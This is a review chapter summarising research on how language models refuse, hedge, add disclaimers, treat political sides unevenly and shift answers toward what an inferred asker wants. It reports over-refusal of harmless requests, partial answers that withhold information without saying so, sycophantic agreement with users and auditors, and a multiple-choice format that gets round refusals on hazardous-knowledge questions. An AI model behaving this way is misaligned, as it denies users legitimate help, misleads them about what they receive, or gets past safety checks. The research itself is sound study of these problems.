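*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies refusals by the reason given. The examples in the table are invented replies to the caffeine question.

| Kind | Reason given | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | None | "I can't help with that." |
| Capacity-based | The model lacks an ability or some information | "I can't see your medical records, so I can't give you a limit." |
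| Policy-based | The developer's rules | "My guidelines don't allow me to give medical limits." |
| Ethics-based | The request is harmful, illegal or wrong | "It would be irresponsible to encourage heavy caffeine use." |

A refusal is *explicit* if it directly states that the model won't or can't do what the user asked. It is *implicit* if the user has to infer this, for instance from a reply that discusses only the dangers of caffeine. The taxonomy also treats a response as non-compliant if it helps substantially with something else but provides none of what the user requested. Many replies that OpenAI would count as helpful redirections are therefore refusals under this taxonomy.

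Li and colleagues gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and used GPT-5.5 to label the 3,200 responses, after checking its labels against human ones on 100 examples. The models complied fully 17% of the time and partially 4% of the time. They refused 77% of the time, and an external filter blocked most of the remaining responses. The models gave ethical reasons for 70% of the refusals, policy reasons for 6% and lack of capacity for 1%, and gave no reason for the other 23%. Ninety percent of the refusals were explicit, so a user making a plainly harmful request would usually know that the model had refused.

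The bare refusals came mostly from older models. They made up 92% of GPT-4o's refusals and 68–77% of those from two Llama 3.1 models, whereas 92% of Claude Opus 4.6's refusals gave an ethical reason. Models released by OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in only 0–4%. Newer models more often explain the refusal and suggest an alternative, but they also pass judgement on the request. Even when the topic was suicide or self-harm, about 40% of refusals described the request as wrong.

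These comparisons are approximate because each model's percentages cover only the prompts it declined. The prompts were chosen to be harmful, so the results don't show how models phrase false refusals. Other experiments, covered later, examine how refusals change with the asker's persona or the format of the answer.

### The refusal sentence in the training data

The wording of refusals in training examples can affect which requests a model refuses. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each example refusal into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the explanation that follows it. They trained four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the safety replies.

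They then tested the models on two sets of harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about where to "shoot" a good photo. Partial refusals and overly cautious replies counted as failures. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell has two figures, which come from two separate test sets.

| Safety replies in training | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
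|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence and explanation | 39%, 41% | 2%, 2% |
| Refusal sentence only | 48%, 44% | 3%, 2% |
| Explanation only | 71%, 60% | 2%, 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 80%, 72% | 4%, 5% |

Removing the stock sentence cut false refusals from about 60% to between 29% and 40%, and explanations that named the requested act reduced them further. Safety also fell slightly. On one set of harmful requests, Mistral-7B went from answering none to answering 6%, or 8% when the explanations named the act.

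Several follow-up tests suggest that using a fixed opening matters as much as what the opening means. When Kim and Kim moved the refusal sentence to the end of the reply, Llama answered 60% and 54% of the harmless requests in the two test sets. When they replaced the refusal with "Thank you for asking!" at the start of every explanation, it answered only 44% and 46%, although that phrase is not a refusal. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of one raised the figures to 55% on both sets. A model always trained on the same opening after alarming words may learn to produce it whenever such words appear.

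To test this more directly, they added the refusal sentence only to replies to requests containing one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", Llama answered 72% of harmless "shoot" questions, down from 88%, while the versions trained on other words still answered 88–90%. The result for "money" was less clear, because the model answered fewer money questions whichever word they had chosen.

The models were small and learned only by imitation, so the size of the effect may differ in a commercial assistant. But the experiment shows that a model can refuse harmless questions because of a pattern in its training data, even without a rule against the content. Removing the stock sentence also has a drawback, because a model trained only on explanations tends to refuse implicitly, without telling the user it has declined.

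### How people react

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people judge five kinds of response: a bare refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection, a partial answer and a full answer. Each participant asked each of four chatbots two questions, giving 3,840 ratings. The questions, such as how vaccines work, looked harmless, but each came with a benign or malicious motive for the participant to adopt. GPT-4o had written the responses in advance. Participants rated them on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration.

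People liked full answers best, whatever motive they were assigned. Partial answers came second, and lowered positive ratings by less than half as much as bare refusals did. Explained refusals and redirections ranked between partial answers and bare refusals.

The partial answers in this study were deliberately vague or incomplete, and the instructions for writing them prohibited saying that anything was missing. Participants rated them as less compliant than full answers, so they noticed some difference. But participants were not asked what the answers had left out, or whether they would have liked the answers as much if they had known. Their preference for partial answers is therefore partly a preference for answers that withhold information without saying so.

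Zheng and colleagues also scored the responses with five reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. These often ranked partial answers below every other kind of refusal, and several ranked bare refusals highest when the user's motive was malicious. Bharadwaj and colleagues, by contrast, found that reward models favoured vague answers to ordinary questions more than people did. Whether a reward model encourages vagueness may therefore depend on how sensitive the question seems, though the two studies used different questions and responses.

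People can even prefer a wrong answer to a refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 participants each saw 18 questions with a system's responses, including both correct and wrong answers. For most participants, it also refused two or four of the questions, sometimes giving a reason. These refusals concerned a lack of reliable information, not safety.

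Participants rated wrong answers as less accurate than correct ones but still found them more satisfying than refusals. On a five-point scale, unexplained refusals averaged about 1.2. An explanation raised the average to 1.91 when there were two refusals, but only to 1.41 when there were four, an increase too small to be statistically reliable. Refusing some questions also did not make the system's other answers seem more accurate. A model trained only on satisfaction ratings like these would learn to guess when it did not know the answer.

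## Audits of health and political answers

Researchers outside the AI companies usually cannot retrain a commercial assistant or compare it with its base model, but they can audit it by sending it many questions and counting features of the answers. An audit shows what users are likely to receive, but it gives weaker evidence of why the assistant answers that way. Auditors can also test whether the assistant is equally cautious across cases by changing one detail of a question, such as the illness, the country or the person asking, and counting again.

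### Medical disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted disclaimers, statements about the limits of the answer or the model, such as "I am not a doctor". In early 2025 they asked 17 language models 500 medical questions that people often search for online, three times each. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the model released in 2022, 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

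Some of these averages depend on very few models. The 2022 average comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. Most of the 2024 average comes from one of that year's nine models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which added disclaimers to 57.2% of its answers. The other eight averaged about 1%, so most developers' models had nearly stopped giving disclaimers by then.

The rate of disclaimers also varied by topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can also be dangerous. Across all the models, the rate was 14.1% for symptoms and treatment, 12.6% for mental health and 2.5% for drug safety. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers may prioritize emotionally sensitive subjects in their policies.

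In a separate test on medical images, models gave more disclaimers when the image showed signs of serious disease, and the more accurate models gave fewer. The paper reports that disclaimer rates for images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but this is hard to reconcile with its other figures. One of the four models from 2025 had rates between 26% and 69%, depending on the type of image, which would put the 2025 average near 10% even if the other three gave none.

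### Clinicians, carers and patients

Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, audited 41 models from eight developers on mental health. They wrote 19 short cases, each in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a carer describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. Each version came with five questions, one on what the model would recommend and one each on medicines, therapy, procedures and apps. They put each question to each model three times and collected 35,055 answers.

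Of the answers, 85% advised seeing a professional and 11% contained a disclaimer, as judged by a language model. Patients and carers got the advice in 95% of answers and a disclaimer in 14%, compared with 66% and 6% for clinicians. All 41 models gave the advice more often to patients and carers than to clinicians, but the size of the gap varied widely, as in these six examples.

| Model | Advice to see a professional: clinician | Advice to see a professional: patient | Disclaimer: clinician | Disclaimer: patient |
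|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 43% | 99% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 94% | 20% | 62% |
| Grok 4.6 | 77% | 100% | 7% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 99% | 0% | 28% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 51% | 62% | 0% | 1% |

The versions differed in style and content as well as in who was asking. The clinician's version read like a medical chart, while the patient's had typing mistakes. The clinician's version also named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that involved a condition, while the carer's named it in only six and the patient's in seven. Some of the extra advice may therefore be a response to an undiagnosed problem.

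The 85% figure is also uncertain. In a sample of 200 answers, human coders found professional advice in 74% and the judge found it in 85%. Two coders agreed on 77% of answers, which is only modestly better than chance because the feature is so common.

Patients also got less specific answers. Lisdexamfetamine is the only medicine the US drug regulator has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what it would recommend, the model included the drug in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% to carers and 18% to patients. When the question was about medicines, the figures were 91%, 83% and 79%. Among answers that mentioned the drug, 70 of 240 to clinicians gave a dose, compared with 4 of 265 to patients and carers, which usually mentioned a prescriber instead.

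The same descriptions led the models to the drug once the question mentioned medicines, so they had clearly not lost this information, and the missing diagnosis cannot explain most of the gap. Twenty models that never volunteered the drug to patients still rated it +2.2 for them, on a scale from −3 to +3, when they had to score a list of options. Not mentioning it may have been sensible, because the drug carries significant risks for people with anorexia or bulimia, who can describe themselves in similar ways.

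### Comparing the two audits

The 11% in the later audit looks like a rebound from 0.97%, but the two studies measured different things.

| | Sharma and colleagues | Flathers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 17, released from 2022 to 2025 | 41, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to models of 2026 |
| Questions | Common searches in five areas of medicine | Requests for recommendations in mental health cases |
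| What counts as a disclaimer | Saying that the model is not a medical professional | Saying that it is an AI, not a doctor or not qualified |
| "See your doctor" | Left out | Counted separately |
| Method | Search for set phrases, with manual review | Language model as judge, checked against people |

If an assistant answered the caffeine question with "about 400 milligrams, but check with your doctor", neither Sharma and colleagues nor Flathers and colleagues would record a disclaimer, but Flathers and colleagues would count the answer among the 85%. Disclaimers can therefore fall steeply while models still nearly always refer patients to a professional.

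The disclaimer rate also depends on which models are tested. In the later audit, 21 of the 41 models gave disclaimers in fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus, from a developer that the earlier study did not include, gave them in 91%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which appears in both studies, gave disclaimers in 80.7% of mental health answers in the first, but in between 4% and 24% in the second, depending on who was asking. Different questions and counting rules can apparently change the rate as much as several years of new models, although OpenAI may also have changed the model behind that name.

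Comparisons within the later audit avoid most of these problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave patients a disclaimer in 12% of answers and referred them to a professional in 94%, while the three GPT-5.6 models gave disclaimers in at most 1% and referrals in 100%. Disclaimers seem to have nearly disappeared from OpenAI's models, while referrals remained. Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern in disclaimers across developers or generations.

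### Paired prompts and hedging

Political questions often have no agreed answer, so auditors compare a model's answers with each other. In a *paired-prompt* design, two requests differ only in the side, country or group they concern. Auditors then look for differences in how much the model helps, how it frames the subject and how often it hedges.

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, asked 11 models to write passages for and against positions on 14 topics, in 16 languages. One request might be for a news article supporting environmental policies, and its counterpart for one opposing them. One of the 11, Gemini 3 Flash, also served as the judge and scored how much each passage hedged:

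1. The passage argues its case with no caveats.
2. It includes one minor caveat.
3. It includes several caveats, but the position is still clear.
4. It qualifies the position heavily.
5. It hedges so much that the position is hard to make out.

Con passages scored 0.43 points higher than pro passages on average, the same gap as if 43 of every 100 con passages had scored one point higher and the rest had scored the same. Con passages scored higher in every language, by 0.18 to 0.71 points, and the gaps in English and German were well above average. By model, the gap ranged from 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash, which was grading its own passages, to 0.88 for Cohere's Aya Expanse.

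Outright refusals followed the same pattern. The models refused con requests 2.86 times as often as pro requests, but refused only about 1% of all requests, and three models produced 84% of the refusals.

The judge also assessed whether the model helped both sides equally, using a rubric Anthropic published in 2025. It marked 14.5% of 12,318 pairs as uneven, and the uneven pairs favoured the pro side 11.5 times as often as the con side. Gender, immigration and climate change had the lowest share of even pairs, at only 60–75%.

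The pro side includes support for security measures, national identity and defence operations as well as migration and environmental policies, so it is not always the left-wing side. Some con requests ask for an unusual argument, such as a case against medical services or school systems, and a model might hedge because the case is weak. The hedging gap therefore does not measure left-wing bias or show that the extra caveats were unjustified.

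The measured unevenness also depends on the judge. When three judges graded the same smaller set of pairs, the share marked even ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. All three found unevenness in the same direction and the same problem topics, but Amayuelas and colleagues did not check the grades against human ratings.

They also requested neutral passages and used a classifier to place each one between the same model's arguments for and against. Language, mostly in combination with topic, accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in these positions, and the model for 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic. However, 88% of the total variation came from differences among the ten requests for each combination of model, language and topic, so a single answer in any language is weak evidence of a model's usual position. Each language had only one translation of the prompts, so the translators'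 wording may explain part of the difference between languages.

### Swapping the countries

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera et al., 2026) applied the paired design to international conflicts. Each pair of prompts described an imaginary future violation of international law in which one country attacked another, with the second prompt swapping the two countries' names and changing nothing else. Seven models had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the attacker or defend the target. The study used 5,600 pairs of prompts.

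A judge scored how much the two answers differed in wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame, giving up to three points for each and 15 in total. Two long answers always differ somewhat, so the controls were fictional countries and real ones with no salient recent conflict, such as France and Germany. Every model's answers differed more when the countries were in conflict or political tension than in these controls. The increase in the average score ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B.

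Much of the unevenness in the two Qwen3.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, arose before any legal analysis, when they *rejected the premise*, often by saying that the events described were factually wrong. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of the pairs involving conflict or tension, and Qwen3.5-397B did so in 14.2%. The other models did so in at most 2.8%. Leaving out pairs with a rejected premise lowered Qwen3.5-122B's average score from 4.96 to 3.27.

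Both models were especially uneven when China was one of the countries, which fits the evidence on state censorship covered later. But the unevenness may also arise because a model rates one attack as less plausible than the same attack with the countries' roles reversed. When Abboud and colleagues told the models to treat the scenario as hypothetical, the two Qwen models became more even.

A model can also get a good score by refusing everyone. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score for these countries, 2.87, partly because it often refused both versions of a scenario.

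### Criticism of restrictive leaders

Models can also refuse unevenly when no legal analysis is involved. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested whether models are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism. Meta funds the Board, which reviews the company's content moderation decisions.

The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* tested ten models from six companies, including Meta, with seven kinds of request, such as satirical poems and protest flyers. The Board chose five countries that criminalise criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not have or enforce such laws (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The restrictive laws did not apply to the person asking, because the requests came from an internet address in Australia and the models ran mainly on computers in the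 US.

The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the permissive ones, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*. In an example from ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story, Claude wrote critical pamphlets about Donald Trump and King Charles III but declined to write one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader.

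The difference is substantial, but with only ten countries it is hard to isolate the effect of speech laws. The two groups also differ in other ways, such as how much criticism of their leaders is available in English. The Board could not determine the cause, but suggested that the models may have absorbed biases from their training data, or that companies may have weighed legal and commercial risks.

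### The auditor's politics

Many audits give a model a political questionnaire and place it on a left-right scale. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested how much the result depends on who seems to be asking. Six models answered three standard sets of questions, and by default all six leaned left on each.

One audit compared the models' answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans on the 500 survey questions where the American parties differ most. It then repeated the questions after one sentence in which the asker identified as a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican. A follow-up on 30 questions asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear.

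| Asker | Questions on which answers were closer to Democrats' | Times the model thought the asker wanted the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Politics not stated | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative cue lowered the Democratic share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, while the progressive cue raised it by only 10 to 17. The rightward shift was eight times as large as the leftward one on a finer measure, the average distance between the model's answers and those of each party. Part of this asymmetry is a ceiling effect, because answers already close to Democrats' have little room to move closer.

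When asked who was likely to be asking such questions, the models nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual left-leaning score partly reflects the model's prediction of what an auditor wants. This fits the earlier evidence that assistants tend to agree with users. But Törnberg and Schimmel tested only finished assistants, so their results do not show that preference training caused the shift.

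The wording of the requests is another possible explanation. One that begins "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" can also sound like an instruction to answer as a conservative would. The researchers accept that this probably contributed but argue that it cannot be the whole explanation, because the models predicted that the asker would want Democratic answers even when nobody had mentioned politics.

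When the asker was an ordinary American, a student or a retiree, the answers moved less than a tenth as much as they did for the conservative. A standard audit of the model's default lean may therefore still describe fairly well the answers people get if they do not reveal their politics. It would badly misdescribe the answers a declared conservative gets, so a single bias score cannot describe how the model behaves with everyone.

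### Training models to be consistent

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, tried to remove uneven treatment through further training. They paired subjects with similar roles on opposite sides of American politics, such as socialism and capitalism, and asked models to argue for and against each. They scored the answers in two ways:

- *Sentiment consistency* measures whether the two answers in a pair use similar framing and rhetoric.
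- *Helpfulness consistency* measures how directly and fully each answer does what the user asked.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. One that gives every subject the same vague overview is balanced but unhelpful, while one that adopts whatever slant the user requests is helpful but may frame the two sides very differently. Despite its name, helpfulness consistency is an average over individual answers and does not directly compare the two sides, so a model that helped one side fully and the other not at all would score the same as one that half-helped both.

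The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, with reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts. On half the prompts, they rewarded substantive help and penalised hedging and refusal. On the other half, they multiplied a score for balance by a score for helpfulness, as OpenAI did for safe completions, so a vague answer earned little even if it was perfectly balanced. They defined balance by generating a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic and giving the highest balance score to answers midway between them.

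| Measure | Before training | After training | Best of the other models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% | 47.4% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% | 87.6% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Even-handedness on Anthropic's paired requests | 82% | 98% | 91% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The first two rows favour the trained model because the researchers trained and tested it on the same ideas of balance and helpfulness, though with different judges. Anthropic's requests are a more independent check because their wording differs substantially from the training prompts. The improvement on those requests shows that a model can treat the two sides more evenly without resorting to caveats.

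Even after training, sentiment consistency was far from perfect. The topics came from US and Western politics, the tests covered only single exchanges, and language models wrote the examples that defined left and right. If those examples were biased, training would have moved the model towards a skewed midpoint. Equal treatment is also a questionable goal where the evidence clearly supports one side, though Phan and colleagues intend the method only for contested matters and say it does not change consensus positions.

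### Several causes for the same answer

Making a model more even through further training does not show that earlier post-training made it uneven. A refusal to write a pamphlet about Thailand's king, for example, could have at least four causes.

Thai law punishes criticism of the king, so the training data may contain little of it. The Associated Press story also describes a study by researchers at American universities, published in *Nature* in May 2026, which found that government-influenced text in other languages can affect US-built models. When asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered in English that it is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had intended to influence chatbots.

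Post-training may also have taught the model to avoid the subject, either through an explicit policy or because raters preferred cautious answers. A third possibility is a *system prompt*, instructions that the developer places before the conversation and users usually do not see. Phan and colleagues found that adding Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness to Claude models, without changing the models themselves, made their framing more consistent and their answers less helpful by about the same amount. Finally, a separate filter may have blocked the request, as may have happened with some of the biology refusals described earlier.

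Auditors can rule out some of these causes by choosing how they access a model. Flathers and colleagues used the developers' programming interfaces and added no system prompt, which avoids the instructions built into consumer apps. People using those apps may therefore see different answers. Developers can still place filters behind such an interface and can update some models without changing their names.

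Abboud and colleagues tested only models with publicly available weights, again without a system prompt. The Qwen models therefore probably rejected a premise for one country and accepted it for another because of their training, rather than because of hidden instructions or external filters. The study did not include the models' base versions, so it cannot separate the effects of pretraining text from those of post-training.

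## The same content asked for in another form

When a model refuses to answer, researchers can check whether it could have answered by asking for the same content in another form. If the model declines an open question but picks the right answer from a list, the refusal was probably not due to ignorance. Changing the form can also uncover bias, because a model may describe a group favourably when asked about it but still judge its members harshly.

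### Multiple choice and open questions

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats in two small assistants, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They used WMDP, a public benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that measures hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. To make open versions, they removed the four options and reworded the 23% of questions that depended on them. For the caffeine question, this would mean asking for the daily limit instead of listing 100, 200, 400 and 800 milligrams and asking for a letter.

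Llama received each open question ten times and Qwen eight times. Llama refused in about 10% of attempts and Qwen in about 1%. Refusal rates varied widely between questions, and Llama refused some more than half the time. Both models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even of those questions. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same whether they had refused the open version often, occasionally or never.

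The models were therefore not refusing the questions they had learned least about. But choosing from four options is easier than writing an answer, because a random guess is right a quarter of the time and a model can sometimes rule out wrong options. The result is good evidence that the models could recognise correct answers to the questions they refused, but weaker evidence that they could have written correct answers themselves.

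A language model processes text in a series of layers. To find the cause, Epifantsev and colleagues estimated after each layer which word the model was likely to produce next. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply within a few layers, about halfway through Llama, while the probability of starting a refusal stayed near zero. On open questions, the probability of a refusal rose gradually over many layers. They conclude that the model settles on a letter early, and that this prevents a refusal from forming.

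Llama's activations fit this account. The researchers measured how closely these activations matched a pattern that distinguishes requests a model refuses from requests it answers. The similarity was about 0.34 for plainly harmful requests and 0.03 for harmless ones. Open-ended questions that Llama usually refused scored 0.11–0.12, but the same questions scored only about 0.035 as multiple choice, close to the level for harmless requests.

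The researchers also switched off the ten components that contributed most to Llama's choice of letter. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 77% to 65%, and the probability of starting a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Switching off random components in the same layers had little effect. This supports the idea that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the rise in refusals was small, and it did not occur when the model's standing instructions required it to answer with only a letter.

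The evidence for the mechanism is much weaker in Qwen. Switching off the equivalent components did not restore refusals, the similarity scores were near zero in both formats, and Qwen refused too few open questions for a reliable comparison.

In both models, the instruction about how to answer reduced refusals more than the list of options did. The test in Llama used 154 questions that it usually refused in open form but answered correctly as multiple choice. With the options but no instruction about format, the probability that Llama would start a refusal was still about 50%. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter cut it to about 5%.

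This affects how to read benchmark scores, which developers use in part to judge whether a model is safe to release. A high score on WMDP shows that a model can pick out hazardous facts, but even a model that never refuses on the benchmark may refuse to explain those facts to a user in conversation. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that safety scores on other tests changed by 5 to 20 percentage points when the same items were put in a different format, and recommends reporting results in both formats.

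Format also matters for questions about values. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) had 11 models judge restrictions on rights, both on a five-point scale and in their own words. No model differed significantly from human judgements on the scale, but nine did in their open answers, and most of those nine endorsed restrictions more often than people did.

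Changing the format does not shift models' answers in a consistent direction. *GYROval* (2026) reviews conflicting results. In one study, models' choices looked nearly random after the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In another, models matched particular cultures more closely in free answers, and in a third, their views were fairly consistent in both formats. A difference between formats therefore does not show that one answer is the model's real view and the other hides it.

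### Personas and forced answers

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) studied false refusals on three harmless tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how polite a text is, and rating how offensive it is. The study tested 16 open models with 15 personas defined by race, gender, religion or disability. The prompts asked how such a person would label the text, so the model had to speak for the persona rather than treat it as the user.

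The models refused 1.4% of the logic questions, 5.6% of the politeness questions and 14.7% of the offensiveness questions. On the offensiveness questions, adding a persona raised Qwen1.5-32B's refusal rate from zero to 17.3% and Gemma2-9B's from almost zero to 13.2%.

Across the politeness and offensiveness tasks, the models refused most often when the persona was a Black person (14.7%) or a White person (12.3%), and least often when it was an able-bodied person (4.2%). Minority status alone does not explain this pattern, since the White persona had the second-highest rate. The models may have been avoiding generalisations about what any racial group thinks. Overall, the choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt.

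The prompts also varied in how strictly they demanded an answer. Some prompts allowed an explanation, some asked for only a label, and some added that the model had to choose one. The table shows refusals on the offensiveness task. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming each kind of prompt made up a third of the total, as planned in the study.

| Model | All prompts | Explanation allowed | Label only or forced choice (implied) |
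|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 76.5% | 60.9% | About 84% |
| Llama-2-13B | 87.4% | 74.3% | About 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 54.6% | About 8% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 17.3% | 52.0% | About 0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 13.2% | 39.7% | About 0% |

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that models tend to refuse more when the prompt does not force an answer. This fits the bottom three rows and the results for multiple-choice questions. But judging by the averages, the two Llama 2 models refused more under the stricter prompts. These opposing effects may partly explain why wording mattered least overall. The counts are approximate because the researchers detected refusals by their opening words, including "No," and so may have counted some genuine answers as refusals.

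These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the newer Llama and Qwen versions almost never refused. Llama-3.2-3B refused only 0.1% of the offensiveness questions. But false refusals still occur. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), recent models refused under 3% of the harmless prompts in older test sets but 15–45% of those in a newer, harder one. The persona study is therefore better evidence that form can affect refusals than a guide to how often current assistants refuse.

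*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) varied the identity of the person asking. It gave two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia and asked for a one-sentence response. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean male sales executive. In others, the user gave no personal details but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

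Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse users who said they were Black than users who said they were White. It also failed to complete the task, usually by asking for more text, 630 times when users said they were Black but only 116 times when the instruction was in African American English. Haq and Saldías suggest that the dialect doesn't trigger safeguards that react to explicit mentions of identity.

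Their counts support a simpler explanation, that the personal introduction raised refusals and the dialect did not lower them below the ordinary level. With no stated identity, instructions in standard English led to 95 of these failures, slightly fewer than instructions in African American English. Safety may also have had little to do with the increase, because only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures across all conditions were outright refusals. The study used a single synthetic instruction for each dialect, so real speakers might get different results.

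### Asking for an opinion and arguing for one

Assistants often decline to give opinions on contested subjects, but they will discuss the same subjects with someone who takes a side. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás et al., 2026) compared the two situations in 13 assistants. Claude Opus 4.6 played the user in five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, including the death penalty and the shape of the Earth. In the direct conversations, the user pressed for the assistant's opinion, while in the indirect ones, the user debated the topic without ever asking for an opinion. A second model then judged the assistant's final reply.

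Llama 4 Maverick refused to engage in 29.8% of the direct conversations. The next highest rate was 8.8%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the debates, no assistant refused more than 1% of the time, partly because the user in that design never asks for an opinion, which leaves the assistant less to decline.

The assistants engaged more in debates, but they usually did not reveal a fixed opinion. On each topic, one user supported a claim and another opposed it, so an assistant with a settled view should have taken the same side both times. The typical assistant sided with both users on 50% of topics in direct conversations and on 79% in debates. For Llama 4 Maverick, this share rose from 34% to 95%. An assistant that refuses to state an opinion may therefore have no stable opinion and may just tend to agree with the person talking.

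The scoring may explain part of the increase, since the judge looked for stated opinions in the direct conversations and for concessions in the debates. Results also varied by assistant. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with both users on only 8% of topics in debates, and Kimi K2 did so less often in debates (24%) than when asked directly (32%).

### Describing a group and judging its speakers

Indirect questions can also reveal biases that do not appear in answers to direct ones. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential example, tested 12 versions of five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with tweets in African American English and in standard English. The main set paired 2,019 tweets in the dialect with standard English translations. The prompts never mentioned race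 and asked only what the writer was like. The researchers also asked the models directly about African Americans.

GPT-3.5 associated African Americans with words such as "brilliant" and "passionate", but speakers of the dialect with words such as "lazy" and "aggressive". To examine the effect of training, Hofmann and colleagues compared it with GPT-3, an earlier model trained without human feedback. The table gives the average favourability of each model's five strongest associations, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive).

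| Question | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| What are African Americans like? | −0.22 | +1.05 |
| What is the writer of this dialect text like? | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The answers about African Americans improved sharply, but the judgements of dialect speakers barely changed. The models showed the same bias in hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant. Across the models, the conviction rate was 68.7% when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English.

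Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to conceal racism that remains at a deeper level. Their results show that improving one kind of answer did not improve the other, but not that anything was concealed. The researchers note that developers had no measures against covert prejudice at the time. Training may have changed answers that mention race and left other judgements alone. GPT-3.5 also differs from GPT-3 in more than its use of human feedback, so comparing them is less clean than comparing a base model with the assistant trained from it.

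### A failure to notice

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) made that cleaner comparison with Llama 3 and proposed a different explanation. Their main task came from word-association tests like the one that *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) adapted from a psychological test for people. The model had to pair the words "black" and "white" with positive and negative words, such as "innocent" and "guilty". In a separate task, it rated how much it agreed with the same associations.

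The table shows how often the 70-billion-parameter versions gave the answer biased against "black". An unbiased model would score about 50% on the pairing tasks and close to zero on the agreement task.

| Task | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Rate agreement with the association | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Pair "black" and "white" with other words | 64.1% | 91.4% |
| Same, with the words marked as colours | Not given | 93.6% |
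| Same, with typically Black and White names | Not given | 38.5% |

Post-training nearly eliminated agreement with the stereotypes but made the biased pairings more common. The assistant treated the unmarked words much as it treated colours, and the bias disappeared when names made the racial meaning obvious. Sun and colleagues suggest that the assistant does not detect that race might be involved, so its safeguards for questions about race do not take effect.

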